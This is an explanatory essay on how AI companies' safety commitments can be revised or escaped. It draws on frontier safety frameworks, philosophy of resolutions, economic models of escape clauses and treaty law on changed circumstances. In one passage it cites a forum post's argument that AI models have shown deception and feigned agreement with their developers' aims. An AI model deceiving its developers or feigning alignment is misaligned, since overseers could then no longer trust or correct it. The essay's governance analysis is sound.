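# Revision Clauses and Escape Hatches in Safety Commitments

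## Why a commitment needs both firmness and a way to change

A safety commitment is a promise about what an organisation will do, or stop doing, if some danger appears. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have published such promises since 2023 and revised them many times. People disagree about how hard they should be to revise.

Suppose a developer promises in 2024 that if one of its models becomes able to coach a novice through building a biological weapon, it will guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) well enough to keep terrorists out. It also promises to stop training until that security is ready. Two years later, tests suggest that its newest model is close to this ability. The security work needs another year, and a rival is a few months behind. The developer's leaders announce that the security requirement was a mistake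 and that training will continue.

A developer that revises a safety requirement may be right that it should change, or may have written the commitment so that it could get out of the requirement later. Outsiders can't tell which from the announcement, because it would read the same in both cases.

The case is invented, but the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer, uses nearly the same promise as its worked example. In that example, the novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and the danger line is something like a 10% chance of success. A developer without the safeguards should not deploy or even store a model that crosses this line, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, removed a pause commitment of this general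 kind.

### AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its AI models become more dangerous. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the safeguards are required.

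METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had still not published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. All twelve frameworks had provisions for updating them, but only nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

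Frameworks began as voluntary documents. In announcing the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require something similar from the largest developers. Revision is now routine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4.

### Two errors

The developer in the opening case can go wrong in two ways. The first is to keep a promise that has become harmful. The promised security might block a route that no thief would use, while building it occupies engineers who could have closed the routes thieves do use. Or the pause might hand the lead to a rival with no safeguards. In either case, keeping the promise increases the danger it was meant to reduce.

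The opposite error is to drop a promise just before it is needed. Most of the value of a promise to pause lies in the few months when pausing is difficult, and a conditional promise requires little until its condition is met. The Carnegie Endowment counts this as an attraction, because people who think the dangerous capability will never arrive can sign too, expecting to pay for little more than some testing. But it also means that two years of compliance are weak evidence about the third.

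Anthropic says its framework pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse because staff came to treat the safeguards as a requirement for launching models. It activated the filters in May 2025. This is a company's assessment of its own policy, but the mechanism is believable. It depends on firmness, because engineers who expect the requirement to be dropped before launch have less reason to hurry.

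In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton names the same two errors in individuals. He defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat later desires. Weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires it was supposed to defeat. Stubbornness is unreasonably persisting with one, as when someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, finds the thirst far worse than expected, and carries on anyway. Because both definitions depend on what is reasonable, knowing whether a person kept a resolution is not enough to tell which failing, if any, they showed.

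Reducing the number of harmful commitments that stay in force tends to increase the number of sound ones that are lost, and vice versa. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred developers each ask to revise a commitment when the time comes to keep it, and that 40 of the commitments have become harmful while 60 are still sound. Refusing every request would keep all 40 harmful commitments in force, while granting every request would lose all 60 sound ones. A review board that reads the evidence might approve 30 of the 40 deserving requests and mistakenly approve 20 of the other 60, leaving 10 harmful commitments in force and losing 20 sound ones. If the board became stricter and approved only 15 of the deserving requests and 5 of the others, 25 harmful commitments would stay in force and 5 sound ones would be lost.

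Each board makes 30 errors in total. The stricter one just makes fewer of one kind and more of the other. To reduce both kinds, the board would have to get better at telling deserving requests from undeserving ones, which takes better evidence or a procedure that discourages people from making undeserving requests.

The errors need not be equally bad. Someone who fears a stolen model above all, and thinks an unnecessary pause costs a few months of revenue, will want the strict board, while someone who thinks a pause gives careless rivals the lead will want the lenient one. Much of the disagreement over flexible safety commitments is probably about how bad each error is.

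### Whose judgment to trust

If the developer's leaders simply decide in 2026, they can use what they have learned since 2024, but they may also rationalize, finding reasons for a conclusion they already want to reach, often without noticing. Holton argues that desire can corrupt judgment, so that people do what they think best at the time, though they would have thought otherwise in a calmer moment. He compares suspending a resolution to taking the bolts out of a sluice just to feel the force of the water.

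Part of Holton's evidence comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who offered young children one cookie if they rang a bell at once and two if they waited for an adult. Children who could see the cookies did far worse at waiting, even when those cookies were the reward for waiting. Holton also cites findings that people who dwell on the benefits of holding out are often more likely to give in, because temptation makes those benefits look smaller, though the effect seems to reverse when the benefits are much larger than the temptation. A company board has safeguards that young children lack, such as minutes, lawyers and perhaps a dissenting member. Still, if temptation works by changing what seems true, the sincerity of people asking to revise a commitment is poor evidence that they should.

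Commercial pressure can tempt companies to loosen their safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment expects that in the long run voluntary commitments will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Those opportunities have become very large. Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of stock trading, November 19, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company considers even a six-week delay substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic chose that delay itself, so commercial pressure is not the only influence on a company's decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part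 2*, but argues that competition over good practice can counteract it.

The people who signed commitments in 2024 did not know what they would be dealing with, which is a reason to let those commitments change even if later judgment is suspect. When Anthropic wrote its first framework, in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces; by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and act in many steps without supervision. Because it could not foresee what later models would be like, the company had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined. It then found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the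 results came in. Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the strongest security model weights might need as "currently not possible".

Anthropic wanted to revise its commitments, so its account of how little anyone could have foreseen deserves some caution. But the Carnegie Endowment had made a similar point in 2024, in a primer by someone who had helped develop if-then commitments. It warned that many of the tests and safeguards of the day might look ill-conceived after another year or two.

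People's limited knowledge when they sign a commitment is not always a reason to loosen it later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment people might have written in 2020 to pause if AI systems showed what looks like deception or feigned agreement with their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done all or nearly all of this, so companies should pause now. A defender of the companies could reply that a threshold from 2020 would have been crude, and that researchers have since learned which behaviours matter. A critic could reply that people whose standards are drifting always feel that they are learning. Since nobody signed the 2020 commitment, the exercise cannot show which reply is right.

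Signers can also have interests of their own. A pledge earns praise and attracts recruits immediately, while its burdens come later, if at all. Philosophers call a pure version of this the toxin puzzle, which Ginet discusses in his review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. Someone offers to pay you a huge reward on Tuesday if, on Monday, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin on Wednesday. By Wednesday you already have the money, and drinking gains you nothing. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks it would then be irrational not to reconsider, while Holton's own verdict seems mixed.

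Ginet suggests that a person who makes an ordinary resolution expects that a later change of mind would be an error, while the toxin drinker expects that it would be correct. Two developers could publish identical promises to pause for different reasons. One that promises because it distrusts its own future judgment resembles the ordinary resolver, and one that promises mainly for the credit resembles the toxin drinker.

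Holton's general remedy, as Ginet reports it, is a habit of not reconsidering a resolution unless new and relevant information arrives. This works well for someone giving up cigarettes but less well in AI, where relevant information arrives every month and somebody can always point to it. Resolving not to revise doesn't help much either. Holton holds that a resolution contains a second intention, to stand by the first, but Alida Liberman objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) that the second is as open to temptation as the first alone would be. The same objection applies to a company whose board must approve any loosening of its promises, if the board is under the same pressure that led to the request. The extra step helps more when it involves different people, happens at a different time, or requires the company to give something up.

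People on both sides of the argument over AI frameworks compare a firm commitment to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks. He told the crew to ignore him if he begged for release. Ulysses knew which island he would pass and what the song would do to him, and his crew couldn't be tempted because they had wax in their ears. An AI developer knows much less about what it will face, and many of its employees own shares, so they may also be tempted to abandon the commitment.

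### Ways to loosen a commitment

A good procedure would have to separate honest updating from convenient abandonment. Honest updating is revising a commitment because new information shows that it no longer serves its purpose. Convenient abandonment is dropping a commitment because keeping it has become burdensome, whatever reason the party gives. An honest update can still be mistaken. In a footnote, Holton allows that a person who wrongly, even unreasonably, comes to believe that a resolution rested on a false premise can revise it without weakness of will, provided the belief is not a rationalization triggered by the desires in question.

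The line between the two is blurry when cost is itself relevant information. If pausing would make a careful developer lose its lead to a careless one, then the commercial loss and the safety argument both count against pausing, and the developer may not know which of them drove its decision.

A commitment can loosen in at least six ways. The examples below are invented.

| Way of loosening | What happens | Example |
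|---|---|---|
| Revision clause | A named body may change the commitment by a stated procedure | "The board may amend this policy by majority vote and will publish the new text." |
| Escape clause | A party may depart from the commitment under stated conditions while it stays in force | "We may train past the threshold during a declared national emergency." |
| Withdrawal clause | A party may leave the commitment altogether, usually after notice | "Any signatory may leave this agreement six months after telling the others." |
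| Expiry or scheduled review | The commitment ends, or comes up for reconsideration, on a fixed date | "This policy lapses on 31 December 2027 unless the board renews it." |
| Redefinition of a threshold | The safeguards stay the same, but the point at which the developer owes them moves | Stronger security was due once a model could help a novice with one step of making a weapon; now it is due only if the model can help with every step. |
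| Quiet reinterpretation | The text stays the same, but the developer reads it differently | Managers decide that giving a model to ten partner firms is not "deployment". |

The competitor clause, an escape clause that comes up often in AI, takes effect when a rival developer proceeds without comparable safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment suggests including one in early voluntary commitments so that responsible developers do not fall behind irresponsible ones.

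A developer can use any of the six routes to update a commitment honestly or to abandon it for convenience, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from the route alone. The routes do differ in how much outsiders can see. A developer that publicly invokes a written escape clause has to admit that it is departing from its promise. A developer that redefines a threshold can still claim full compliance, and a quiet reinterpretation may leave no trace. Anthropic acknowledges a similar temptation. It says it could have defined the safeguards for its highest levels so that compliance was easy, but decided against this because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. A commitment with no written exit is therefore not necessarily firm, because the developer may instead loosen it by changing definitions, which fewer people examine.

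A developer may be unable to tell whether it is revising a commitment because it has honestly changed its view or because the commitment has become inconvenient, and it is unclear whether any procedure can separate the two cases. The usual proposals are to penalize revision, require a public explanation, or impose a delay. These measures don't test motives directly, so they work only if developers with honest reasons would still accept the penalty, explain themselves or wait, and enough of the others would not.

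## Formal models of commitments with an exit

Economists would call the revision of a safety commitment a delegation problem. One party sets a rule for another, who knows more about the circumstances but wants something a little different. The two can be the same person or organization at different times, such as a saver and her more impatient later self, or a company's leaders in 2024 and in 2026. Economists have analysed such problems since the late 1970s, mostly with savers, governments and division managers in mind. Their theorems help to work out how an exit must be designed so that only those with good reasons can use it, though they are not evidence about how AI companies behave.

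### A floor with no exit

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who will have to divide a fixed sum between spending right away and saving for later. She doesn't yet know how urgent her spending will be. When the time comes, only she will know, but she will also be tempted to spend too much. Her earlier self can't fine or reward her, but can remove some of her options, for example by locking money away.

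Let θ be the urgency of spending, with an average of 1. The earlier self judges a plan by θU(c) + W(s), where c is spending, s is saving, and U and W measure the satisfaction each brings. The later self maximizes θU(c) + βW(s), where β is at most 1 and a smaller β means a stronger temptation to spend. Dividing the second formula by β gives (θ/β)U(c) + W(s), which ranks plans in the same order. So a tempted person with urgency θ makes the same choice as an untempted person with urgency θ/β. If β is 0.8, for example, a tempted person with urgency 1 chooses the same plan as an untempted person with urgency 1.25, and an outsider who sees only the choice can't tell them apart.

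Temptation can pass for urgency only up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone knows urgency lies between 0.5 and 1.5, with all values equally likely. A tempted person whose urgency is 1.4 wants to spend as much as an untempted person would at 1.75, but urgency never gets that high. Amador and colleagues call such a desire "blatant". The earlier self loses nothing by ruling out spending that no possible urgency could justify.

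They prove that she should go further than this. The best rule always includes a minimum level of saving that binds a whole group of people with the highest urgency, including some whose spending requests an honest person might have made. When it binds some people but not all, the best minimum is right on average for those it binds. In the example, it binds everyone with a true urgency above 1, or half of all cases. These people may spend what an untempted person with an urgency of 1.25 would, which is too much for some of them and too little for others. The minimum should be stricter when temptation is stronger. If β falls to 0.6, it binds about 86% of cases and allows only the spending that an urgency of about 1.07 would justify.

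Above the floor, the person saves as much as she likes. Roughly, a floor alone is the best rule only if cases do not become rare too quickly as urgency rises. If they do, the earlier self can do better by also ruling out a middle range of savings levels. People who would have chosen a level in that range then move to one of its edges, and the earlier self gains if enough of them save more. When temptation is mild, nearly every distribution of urgency meets the condition for a simple floor.

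For an AI developer, the counterpart would be a minimum set of safeguards that no argument can lower, with free choice above it. The case for such a floor depends on knowing how strong an honest reason for lowering the safeguards can be. Amador and colleagues note that the result can fail when urgency has no upper limit. For one standard distribution without a limit, with β at 0.8, the best rule is either no freedom or complete freedom, depending on how common the extreme cases are. This is a problem for AI safety because a developer can claim that pausing would hand the future to a reckless rival, and it is hard to limit how much urgency such a claim implies. People who want a firm floor would need to agree in advance on which reasons will never justify going below it.

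Two of the paper's results were also wrong as stated. Ambrus and Egorov show in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* that the best rule can involve "money-burning", even when there are only two possible levels of urgency. The earlier self may do best to let her later self spend more on condition that she throws some of the money away. Requiring this waste for exit can be worthwhile because a person with a weak reason to exit is less willing to bear it.

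### Why a free exit is worthless

A drafter might write one rule for normal times and a looser one for exceptional times, hoping to avoid the need for a penalty on using the exit. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) models such rules in a trade agreement. Two governments negotiate limits on their tariffs. In every later period, each government faces political pressure from industries that compete with imports. Only that government knows how strong the pressure is, and the pressure is independent from one period to the next. A higher tariff can be jointly efficient when pressure is strong, so some flexibility would benefit both countries.

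Suppose governments agree on a low tariff ceiling for normal times and a high one for exceptional times, and any government can use the high one without penalty. A government that wants a tariff above the low ceiling will then claim that its times are exceptional and set whatever tariff it likes, up to the high ceiling. The agreement therefore works exactly as it would with only the high ceiling.

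A safety framework has the same defect if it lets the developer depart from it "in exceptional circumstances" and the developer alone judges what is exceptional. Such a framework achieves no more than a weaker promise with no escape clause.

Bagwell and Staiger consider three ways to discourage governments from using the exit when they don't need it: a fixed high tariff, payments, and limits on repeated use. Under the first, a government that invokes the clause must apply exactly the high tariff, rather than any tariff up to it. A government under little pressure would find that tariff higher than it wants, so it wouldn't invoke the clause. In a hypothetical AI version, a developer could skip a safeguard to help in a national emergency, provided that it used the model only for emergency work and earned nothing from it. A developer facing a real emergency could accept these conditions, but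 one that wanted to sell the model would have no reason to use the exit.

### Putting a price on exit

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, had already studied an exit with a price agreed in advance. Two countries gain if both keep trade barriers low, but each would gain more in the short run by raising its own. This short-run gain, B, varies from period to period with domestic politics. A country can comply, pay a price k to raise its barriers for one period before returning to compliance, or break the agreement. If it breaks the agreement, the other country never cooperates with it again.

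A country is indifferent between paying to return to the agreement and leaving for good when the price of returning, k, equals some threshold K. If k is no higher than K, the country complies when its gain from raising barriers, B, is below k, and raises them and pays when B is above k. In an invented example where K is 10 and k is 4, a country that could gain 3 complies, while one that could gain 7, or even 20, pays 4 and is back in the agreement the next period. If k is 12 instead, the country never pays. It complies until a period offers it a gain above 12, then leaves permanently.

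If the penalty for using the exit is too low, departures become routine, and the agreement survives but achieves little. An agreement with too high a penalty looks strict until the first severe shock destroys it. Rosendorff and Milner find that two identical countries bargaining before they know their future politics would choose a moderate penalty. They also argue that an exit makes an agreement easier to reach, because neither side has to live with the terms forever.

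K depends on how much a country values future cooperation. If the country cares less about the future, K falls, and the penalty for using the escape clause must fall too or the country will leave the agreement. This makes it harder to penalize exits from AI commitments. A developer that expects the race to be over in two years has little future cooperation to lose, so a penalty large enough to matter may drive it to abandon its framework.

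A country pays voluntarily because it wants to keep its reputation as a cooperator. The international institution only checks that it has paid and tells the other countries. This is one of the better theoretical arguments for making such payments public. If a developer pays for an exit in private, say by funding extra safety research that nobody can see, its rivals have no reason to go on cooperating with it.

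But the penalty separates countries by how much they gain from leaving, not by whether their reasons are good. Rosendorff and Milner count an unexpectedly powerful industry lobby as a shock that the exit should accommodate. Bagwell and Staiger's version with payments makes finer distinctions, because the payment rises with the tariff. They show that sufficiently patient governments could then reach the jointly efficient tariff in every period. But the payment still shows only how much pressure a government is under. That may be enough in trade, where the aim is to keep the agreement in force through periods of political pressure. The parties to a safety commitment would also want to know whether the safeguard still works.

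### Limiting repeated use

Under Bagwell and Staiger's last method, which involves no payment, a government that uses the escape clause in one period cannot use it in the next. Bagwell and Staiger took the idea from the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) agreement on safeguards, under which a country that protects an industry for some number of years must then wait the same number of years before protecting it again.

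The restriction works because a government that escapes now gives up the chance to escape next time. In the model, future pressure is unrelated to present pressure, so every government values that chance equally. A government therefore escapes only when present pressure is above the level at which it is indifferent between using the chance and keeping it. Governments below that level do not falsely claim exceptional pressure.

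The result requires governments to be patient enough to care about the next period. The proof that the restriction makes both countries better off than a single ceiling also assumes that all levels of pressure are equally or almost equally likely, and that the high ceiling is only slightly above the low one.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that pressure in one period is unrelated to pressure in the next. Competition between AI developers seems more like lasting pressure than a series of independent shocks. A government that is under strong pressure today and expects the same tomorrow has the most to gain from escaping now, but also the most to lose from being unable to escape later, so its choice is weaker evidence of its need. Halac and Yared drop the assumption of unrelated shocks in a separate model of government budgets.

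### Checking the reason

Instead of paying for an exit, a party might have to prove that its circumstances are exceptional. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, ask when this kind of exit, an appeal to exception, is worth having. Their model fits a company's headquarters and the manager of one of its divisions. Only the manager knows how much the division needs, and he always wants somewhat more. Headquarters can't use bonuses or fines, but it can pay for an audit that reveals the true need.

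Suppose a division needs between $1 million and $10 million, its manager always wants $2 million more than it needs, and he can spend up to $8 million without asking. If the division needs $5 million, he spends $7 million. If it needs $7 million, he would like $9 million but has to stop at $8 million. If it needs $10 million, he asks for an audit and gets $10 million, which is less than he wants but more than the limit. He can't get $10 million by claiming to need it when the division needs only $7 million, because the audit would reveal the true figure.

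Halac and Yared prove that when audits are cheap enough, the best rule allows free choice up to a threshold and offers an audited exit to those the threshold severely constrains. The published version, *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), contains the same result. Auditing the largest claims gives the neediest divisions the right amount and stops all other divisions from pretending to be among them. Auditing everyone is never best, however cheap audits become.

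When audits cost more, headquarters may do better to audit only middling claims and to offer a very large sum without an audit, which saves the cost of auditing the highest claims. The sum has to be so large that managers with middling needs would find it excessive and not be tempted to take it. Headquarters would be deliberately wasting money in some cases to keep managers honest in others, and it would have to stick to this even when it could see the waste. Halac and Yared show that if headquarters can't bind itself to do this, the threshold with an audited exit is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile at all. Few company boards or regulators can probably bind themselves that tightly, so the threshold rule is probably the relevant one for safety commitments.

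*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) reaches a similar design for tariffs. A government may choose any tariff up to a cap. To go higher, it must pay to verify how much political pressure it is under, and it then gets the tariff that is best for both countries together, not the one it would have chosen itself. The pressure required for escape is greater than the pressure at which the government would want it, because the government ignores the harm its tariff does abroad. A developer asking to drop a safeguard likewise tends to count all of its own savings but only part of the risk to everyone else, so a net benefit to the developer is too low a standard for approval.

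The gap between what a party wants and what is good for everyone grows with the party's power over others. Beshkar and Bond's formulas give a jointly best tariff of about 11%, whatever the country's size, when foreign supply of the good per head is twice the home level and domestic producers get a modest extra weight of 0.2. A country with a tenth of the world market would choose about 14% on its own, and one with three tenths would choose about 18%. Over much of the range they study, countries with more market power should therefore have lower caps and use verified escapes more. By analogy, the developers whose mistakes would harm outsiders most should have the least freedom to depart from their commitments on their own authority.

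Beshkar and Bond also prove that cheaper verification never requires a higher cap and can allow a lower one. Some of the slack in an agreement therefore exists because checking claims is expensive. If the same holds for AI, paying for competent outside auditors could let developers make stricter promises, since a developer with a good reason to depart from a promise could prove it.

### When a price separates honest from convenient exits

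The models in which exit carries a penalty suggest a test, although none of the five papers states it. Suppose that dropping a safeguard is worth H to a developer that is updating honestly and C to one that is abandoning its promise for convenience. Either developer incurs the same penalty, k, if it exits.

A developer exits if its gain is larger than the price. The one with an honest reason exits if k is below H, and the one with a convenient reason stays if k is above C. The price separates them only if

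C < k < H.

A flat exit price must be low enough that a party that has honestly changed its view will still pay it, and high enough to deter a party that merely finds the commitment inconvenient. This sorting condition can be met only if exit is worth more to the first party (H) than to the second (C). If H is $50 million and C is $20 million, any price between them works.

If C is greater than H, no price lets the developer with the honest reason exit while holding the other to its promise. Suppose H stays at $50 million and C rises to $500 million. Both developers exit if the price is below $50 million, and neither does if it is above $500 million. At any price in between, such as $100 million, only the developer abandoning its promise exits, so the charge filters out the wrong developer.

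C may well exceed H for a company in a race. Replacing a useless safeguard often saves only some engineers' time, and much of the benefit of a better one goes to the public. Escaping a sound commitment to pause could gain the company several months' lead over a rival. Rationalization makes this worse, because a developer that has talked itself into believing the safeguard is useless thinks it gains H as well as C, and will give up more to exit than an honest developer would.

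Most provisions of a safety framework seem unlike a pause. They set how often to run tests or when to publish a report, and nobody gains a lead by dropping them. For these provisions, C is probably small and a modest price could work. But prices work least well for the provisions that matter most. The price k also has to stay below K, Rosendorff and Milner's upper limit, or the developer will abandon the whole framework instead of paying to revise part of it.

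Publicity can act as a penalty of this kind. If commentators denounce every loosening of a safety framework in the same terms, honest and convenient revisions are about equally embarrassing, and the same condition applies. A developer with a modest but sound reason will keep a bad rule to avoid the headlines, while one with months of lead at stake will loosen its rule anyway. Publicity works better when readers can check the stated reasons and criticize only those that turn out to be false.

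### Evidence, delay and return

When C exceeds H, a procedure can sort the two developers only if it treats them differently. Three remedies might do this. The calculations below are simple illustrations, not results from the five papers.

The first approach is to demand evidence that is easier to produce when the claim is true. A developer that says a security measure blocks no realistic attack could give independent testers access to its systems and let them look for one that it does block. An honest developer would spend some time and money on this, while a dishonest one would have to fool the testers.

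An imperfect check may not be enough on its own. If H is still $50 million and C is still $500 million, the review costs the applicant $10 million, and the reviewers are right 90% of the time, a developer with a false claim has a 10% chance of gaining $500 million. That chance is worth $50 million on average, so applying is still profitable. If a developer also loses $50 million whenever the reviewers reject its claim, a false claim loses $5 million on average, while an honest one still gains $30 million after accounting for wrongful rejections. The review and penalty together deter the false claim without deterring the honest one, which no flat price could do when C is ten times H.

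Halac and Yared, like Beshkar and Bond, assume that a check reveals the truth. Checks fail when nobody can verify the facts. An auditor can examine whether a safeguard works but may be unable to examine a rival company's secret training run or determine whether a model will become dangerous next year. If reviewers can only guess, true and false claims succeed equally often. But a check on facts doesn't require anyone to judge sincerity, so it can catch a developer that has deceived itself.

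A second remedy is to let the developer revise the commitment but have the change take effect only after a fixed wait. This separates honest requests from opportunistic ones if the wait is longer than the temptation lasts but short enough that an honest revision is still worth making. For example, an obsolete safeguard might cost $10 million a month and otherwise stay in force for two years. Dropping it immediately would save $240 million, and dropping it after a six-month wait would save $180 million, so an honest developer would still apply. Escaping a sound safeguard might be worth $500 million, but only during a three-month window for launching a product. A six-month wait would eliminate that gain, so the developer would have no reason to apply.

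None of the five papers models a waiting period, but Amador and colleagues' set-up gives a reason one might help. Their saver makes good judgments in advance because both the spending and the saving are still in the future. A board that votes today on a rule for next year is in a similar position. The argument covers only temptations that come from giving too much weight to the present. A board that will want market share next year as much as it does now gains nothing from waiting, and a race between AI companies can last for years.

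A six-month delay is also too long in a real emergency where a safeguard is causing harm, for example when a mandatory filter is blocking urgent warnings during a cyberattack. An exception for emergencies solves this only if someone checks the claim; otherwise it recreates Bagwell and Staiger's free exit. A developer that expects to want out next year can also file its request today and keep it pending, so requests would have to expire or be tied to a particular reason.

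The third remedy is to let a developer depart from a commitment for a limited time and then require it to return. Suppose the $500 million gain from convenient abandonment builds up evenly over five years, so that three months of it is worth $25 million. If an honest emergency lasts three months and dealing with it is worth $50 million, H ($50 million) is again larger than C ($25 million), and a price between the two will separate honest departures from convenient ones. Halac and Yared mention a similar rule in public finance. Since 2010, the German parliament has had to approve any use of the escape clause in the country's budget rule, along with a plan for paying back the excess.

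This remedy suits emergencies that end, but if a safeguard has become permanently useless, the developer would still have to go back to it. A replacement fits that case better. The working paper *Contracting with Endogenously Incomplete Commitment* studies exits that end a contract and allow a new one. It finds them valuable when the parties can't write enough contracts at the start to suit every type of party. The benefit of a better-adapted contract has to be weighed against a loss of efficiency over time.

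A ban on repeated use can also bind a party that faces a second real emergency. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, a government that escaped last period must keep to the low ceiling this period even if the pressure on it is at its worst. An obligation to return works only if the escape can be reversed. A government can lower a tariff again, but a developer can't recall model weights once it has published them, and it keeps whatever lead it gained while its safeguards were off. If most of C arrives in the first few weeks, three months of freedom is worth about as much as permanent freedom.

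### What better sorting is worth

A revision procedure can be worth having even if it sometimes misjudges which revisions are justified. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 occasions to consider loosening a commitment, and changed circumstances justify doing so on 300 of them. Without restrictions on revision, the developer loosens the commitment on 90% of the justified occasions and 60% of the other 700. Requiring evidence and a waiting period cuts these rates to 70% and 10%.

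| | Free revision | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions when the change is real (of 300) | 270 | 210 |
| Revisions when it is not (of 700) | 420 | 70 |
| All revisions | 690 | 280 |
| Share of revisions that are honest | 39% | 75% |

Under free revision, an outsider who hears only that a developer has loosened a commitment should think the reason was probably bad. Under the procedure, the same news is three-to-one evidence of a good reason. This also benefits developers with honest reasons, because outsiders are more likely to believe them.

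The improvement comes from raising the ratio between the two rates from 1.5 to 7. Making revision rarer is not enough. Paperwork that deters everyone equally might halve both rates, to 45% and 30%, but then there would be half as many revisions and still only 39% of them would be honest.

The procedure stops 350 unjustified revisions, but it also blocks 60 justified ones that would have gone through before, and each blocked revision leaves a harmful or useless rule in force. The procedure is worthwhile unless blocking a justified revision is at least about six times as bad as allowing an unjustified one. That threshold depends heavily on how often circumstances really change. If they had changed on 600 of the 1,000 occasions, the same procedure would stop 200 unjustified revisions and block 120 justified ones, and it would stop being worthwhile once blocking a justified revision was about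 1.7 times as bad as allowing an unjustified one. People who think AI safety knowledge is advancing quickly therefore have a reason to want lighter procedures, even if they trust the companies no more than anyone else does.

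## Changed circumstances in treaty law

States that sign a treaty, like developers that publish a safety framework, make a promise before they know what keeping it will involve. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main set of rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties, sets out when a state may leave a treaty because circumstances have changed. This exit is an appeal to exception, which means the state has to justify leaving rather than pay for it.

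### The rule and its exception

By default, a treaty binds the states that joined it, and they must perform it in good faith, a rule lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda*. A state can leave if the treaty contains a withdrawal clause or if all the other parties agree. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state can generally leave without the others' agreement only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give twelve months' notice.

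The changed-circumstances doctrine, or *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), is an exception to this default, and Article 62 of the Convention sets out its four conditions. Suppose Northland promises by treaty to supply a border town in Southland with all its drinking water for thirty years. Ten years later, a war elsewhere drives a million refugees into the town, which had 20,000 people when the promise was made, and Northland would have to supply about fifty times as much water. Northland would have a strong case for leaving the treaty, because it could probably meet all four conditions.

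The change must be fundamental. Growth from 20,000 people to 25,000 would not be enough. The parties must also not have foreseen it. If the negotiators had written a clause on sudden growth in the town's population, Northland would have to use that clause.

The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. Both governments counted on the town staying small, so its size qualifies. If Northland had signed mainly to please a friendly president of Southland, the president's defeat at the next election would not qualify, because Southland never agreed on that basis. Finally, the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A fiftyfold increase does this, but a modest rise in the price of pumping water does not. If the refugees arrived in the last week of the thirty years, few obligations would remain to be transformed.

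Article 62 also excludes two cases. A state can't use the doctrine to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, presumably because reopening borders is dangerous. It also can't plead a change that results from its own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation it owes to a treaty partner. If Northland had illegally driven the refugees into Southland, it could not plead their arrival.

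These conditions concern how the change relates to the original bargain, not the state's motive for leaving. Northland's case would be just as good if its government were delighted to have an excuse.

A state that meets the conditions may suspend the treaty instead of ending it. During a suspension, the parties must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. If the change affects only some clauses, the state can normally challenge only those clauses, provided they are separable and the other side did not depend on them when it agreed to the rest.

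### Notice, reasons and objections

Articles 65 to 68 set out the procedure. Northland would have to notify Southland in writing of what it proposes to do and why. It would then have to wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If Southland raised no objection, Northland could carry out its proposal through a formal document, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. It could change its mind at any time before the exit took effect.

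If Southland did object, the two would have to look for a peaceful settlement, for example through negotiation, mediation or arbitration. After twelve months without a solution, either could start conciliation, in which outside experts propose a settlement that neither side has to accept.

Like other delays, the three-month wait could outlast a temptation to exit. It also gives the party that stands to lose from the exit time to read the reasons and contest them. The Convention discourages states from saving a grievance for later use, because a state that learns of a change and then carries on as though the treaty were still in force can lose its right to plead that change.

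While lawyers were drafting these rules, some worried that states could leave treaties too easily without a judge's involvement. According to the *Summary record of the 834th meeting* (1966) of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, one speaker called the draft article inadequate partly because it did not provide for adjudication. AALCO, a legal advisory body of Asian and African states, reported that Turkey saw an "obvious lack of balance" in a draft that created new grounds for exit but no compulsory judicial procedure. The final text added conciliation but still gave states no general right to take a dispute over changed circumstances to court.

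### Hungary and the Danube dams

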